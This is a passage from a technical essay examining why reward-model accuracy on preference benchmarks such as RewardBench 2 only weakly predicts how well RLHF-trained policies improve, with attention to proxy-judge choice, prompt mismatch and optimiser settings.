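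This supports rewarding good reasons during training, but it isn't evidence that accuracy fails to predict results. The better reward model was also more accurate on both benchmarks, by 2.2 and 6.3 points, so choosing by accuracy would have selected it.

### Explanations for weak prediction

Mismatched prompts account for part of the problem. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, with ArmoRM relabelling the preferences, prediction got much worse. The correlation, calculated from their tables, was negative for three of the four policies and about −0.9 for OLMo. Choosing the most accurate reward model would have lost 24% to 28% of the best improvement for every policy except Qwen. But accuracy on the training prompts also predicted poorly, so better-matched prompts would not be enough.

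Rare responses are another candidate, since ranking them wrongly should matter less in a short training run. Shang and colleagues therefore weighted each example by how likely its responses were, but this did not consistently help. The test was weak because they used the average probability per token. If two 100-token responses have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is about 80 million times as likely as the second but gets only 1.2 times the weight.

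In the RewardBench 2 results, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses and among the worst for training. Their errors may lie in responses that the policy gives only later in training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy by giving it the policy's internal activations and retraining its last layers after every step. This raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary RLOO.

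Correcting for the shift may not have caused the improvement. The method collects no new human labels. It assumes the reward model ranked its highest- and lowest-scoring responses correctly and pushes their scores further apart, so it has no direct way to fix a wrong ranking. Wider gaps between scores can speed up policy gradient on their own, as the work on reward variance showed.

Other features of the optimiser could also produce the pattern in RewardBench 2. PPO used a fixed KL coefficient of 0.05, so a reward model with a smaller scale would have moved the policy less, whatever its accuracy. Malik and colleagues checked that the gap remained with a coefficient of 0.0325, but that is a small change if two reward models' scales differ severalfold. They also reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model. This helps to explain why nine reward models ended up so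 close together, since picking the best checkpoint hides any decline that came later. (Shang and colleagues put rewards on a common scale in every batch, so scale can't explain their results.)

The choice of reward model to stand in for the truth probably matters more than the "below 0.4" result suggests. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in place of ArmoRM. They describe the trend as similar, and harm-aware accuracy again had the higher correlation. But the correlations calculated from their table are 0.76 for plain accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, compared with −0.1 and just under 0.4 with ArmoRM.

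Some of this increase is an artefact. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork family as the new stand-in for the truth, and those five produced the largest improvements. A reward model will look accurate and also seem to train well if the model judging it scores responses similarly. Among the other eight, however, the correlations are still about 0.5 and 0.7. The two stand-ins, ArmoRM and the Skywork model, disagree on about 19% of pairs, which is more than the 8-point spread in accuracy among the original 13 reward models (78% to 86%).

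RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) scored the trained policies on standard benchmarks, so an imperfect stand-in for the true reward can't explain its flat PPO results. The harm-aware test used ArmoRM as the stand-in, so its low correlations could reflect flaws in ArmoRM as much as the limits of accuracy as a predictor.

The same experiment could also provide the missing test of a centred distance. Shang and colleagues already sampled ten responses per prompt from each starting policy and scored responses with both the reward models and ArmoRM. Computing the distance for all 13 reward models would require no further training. Because the choice of stand-in changed the result for accuracy so much, it would be worth computing the distance with at least two stand-ins from different families.
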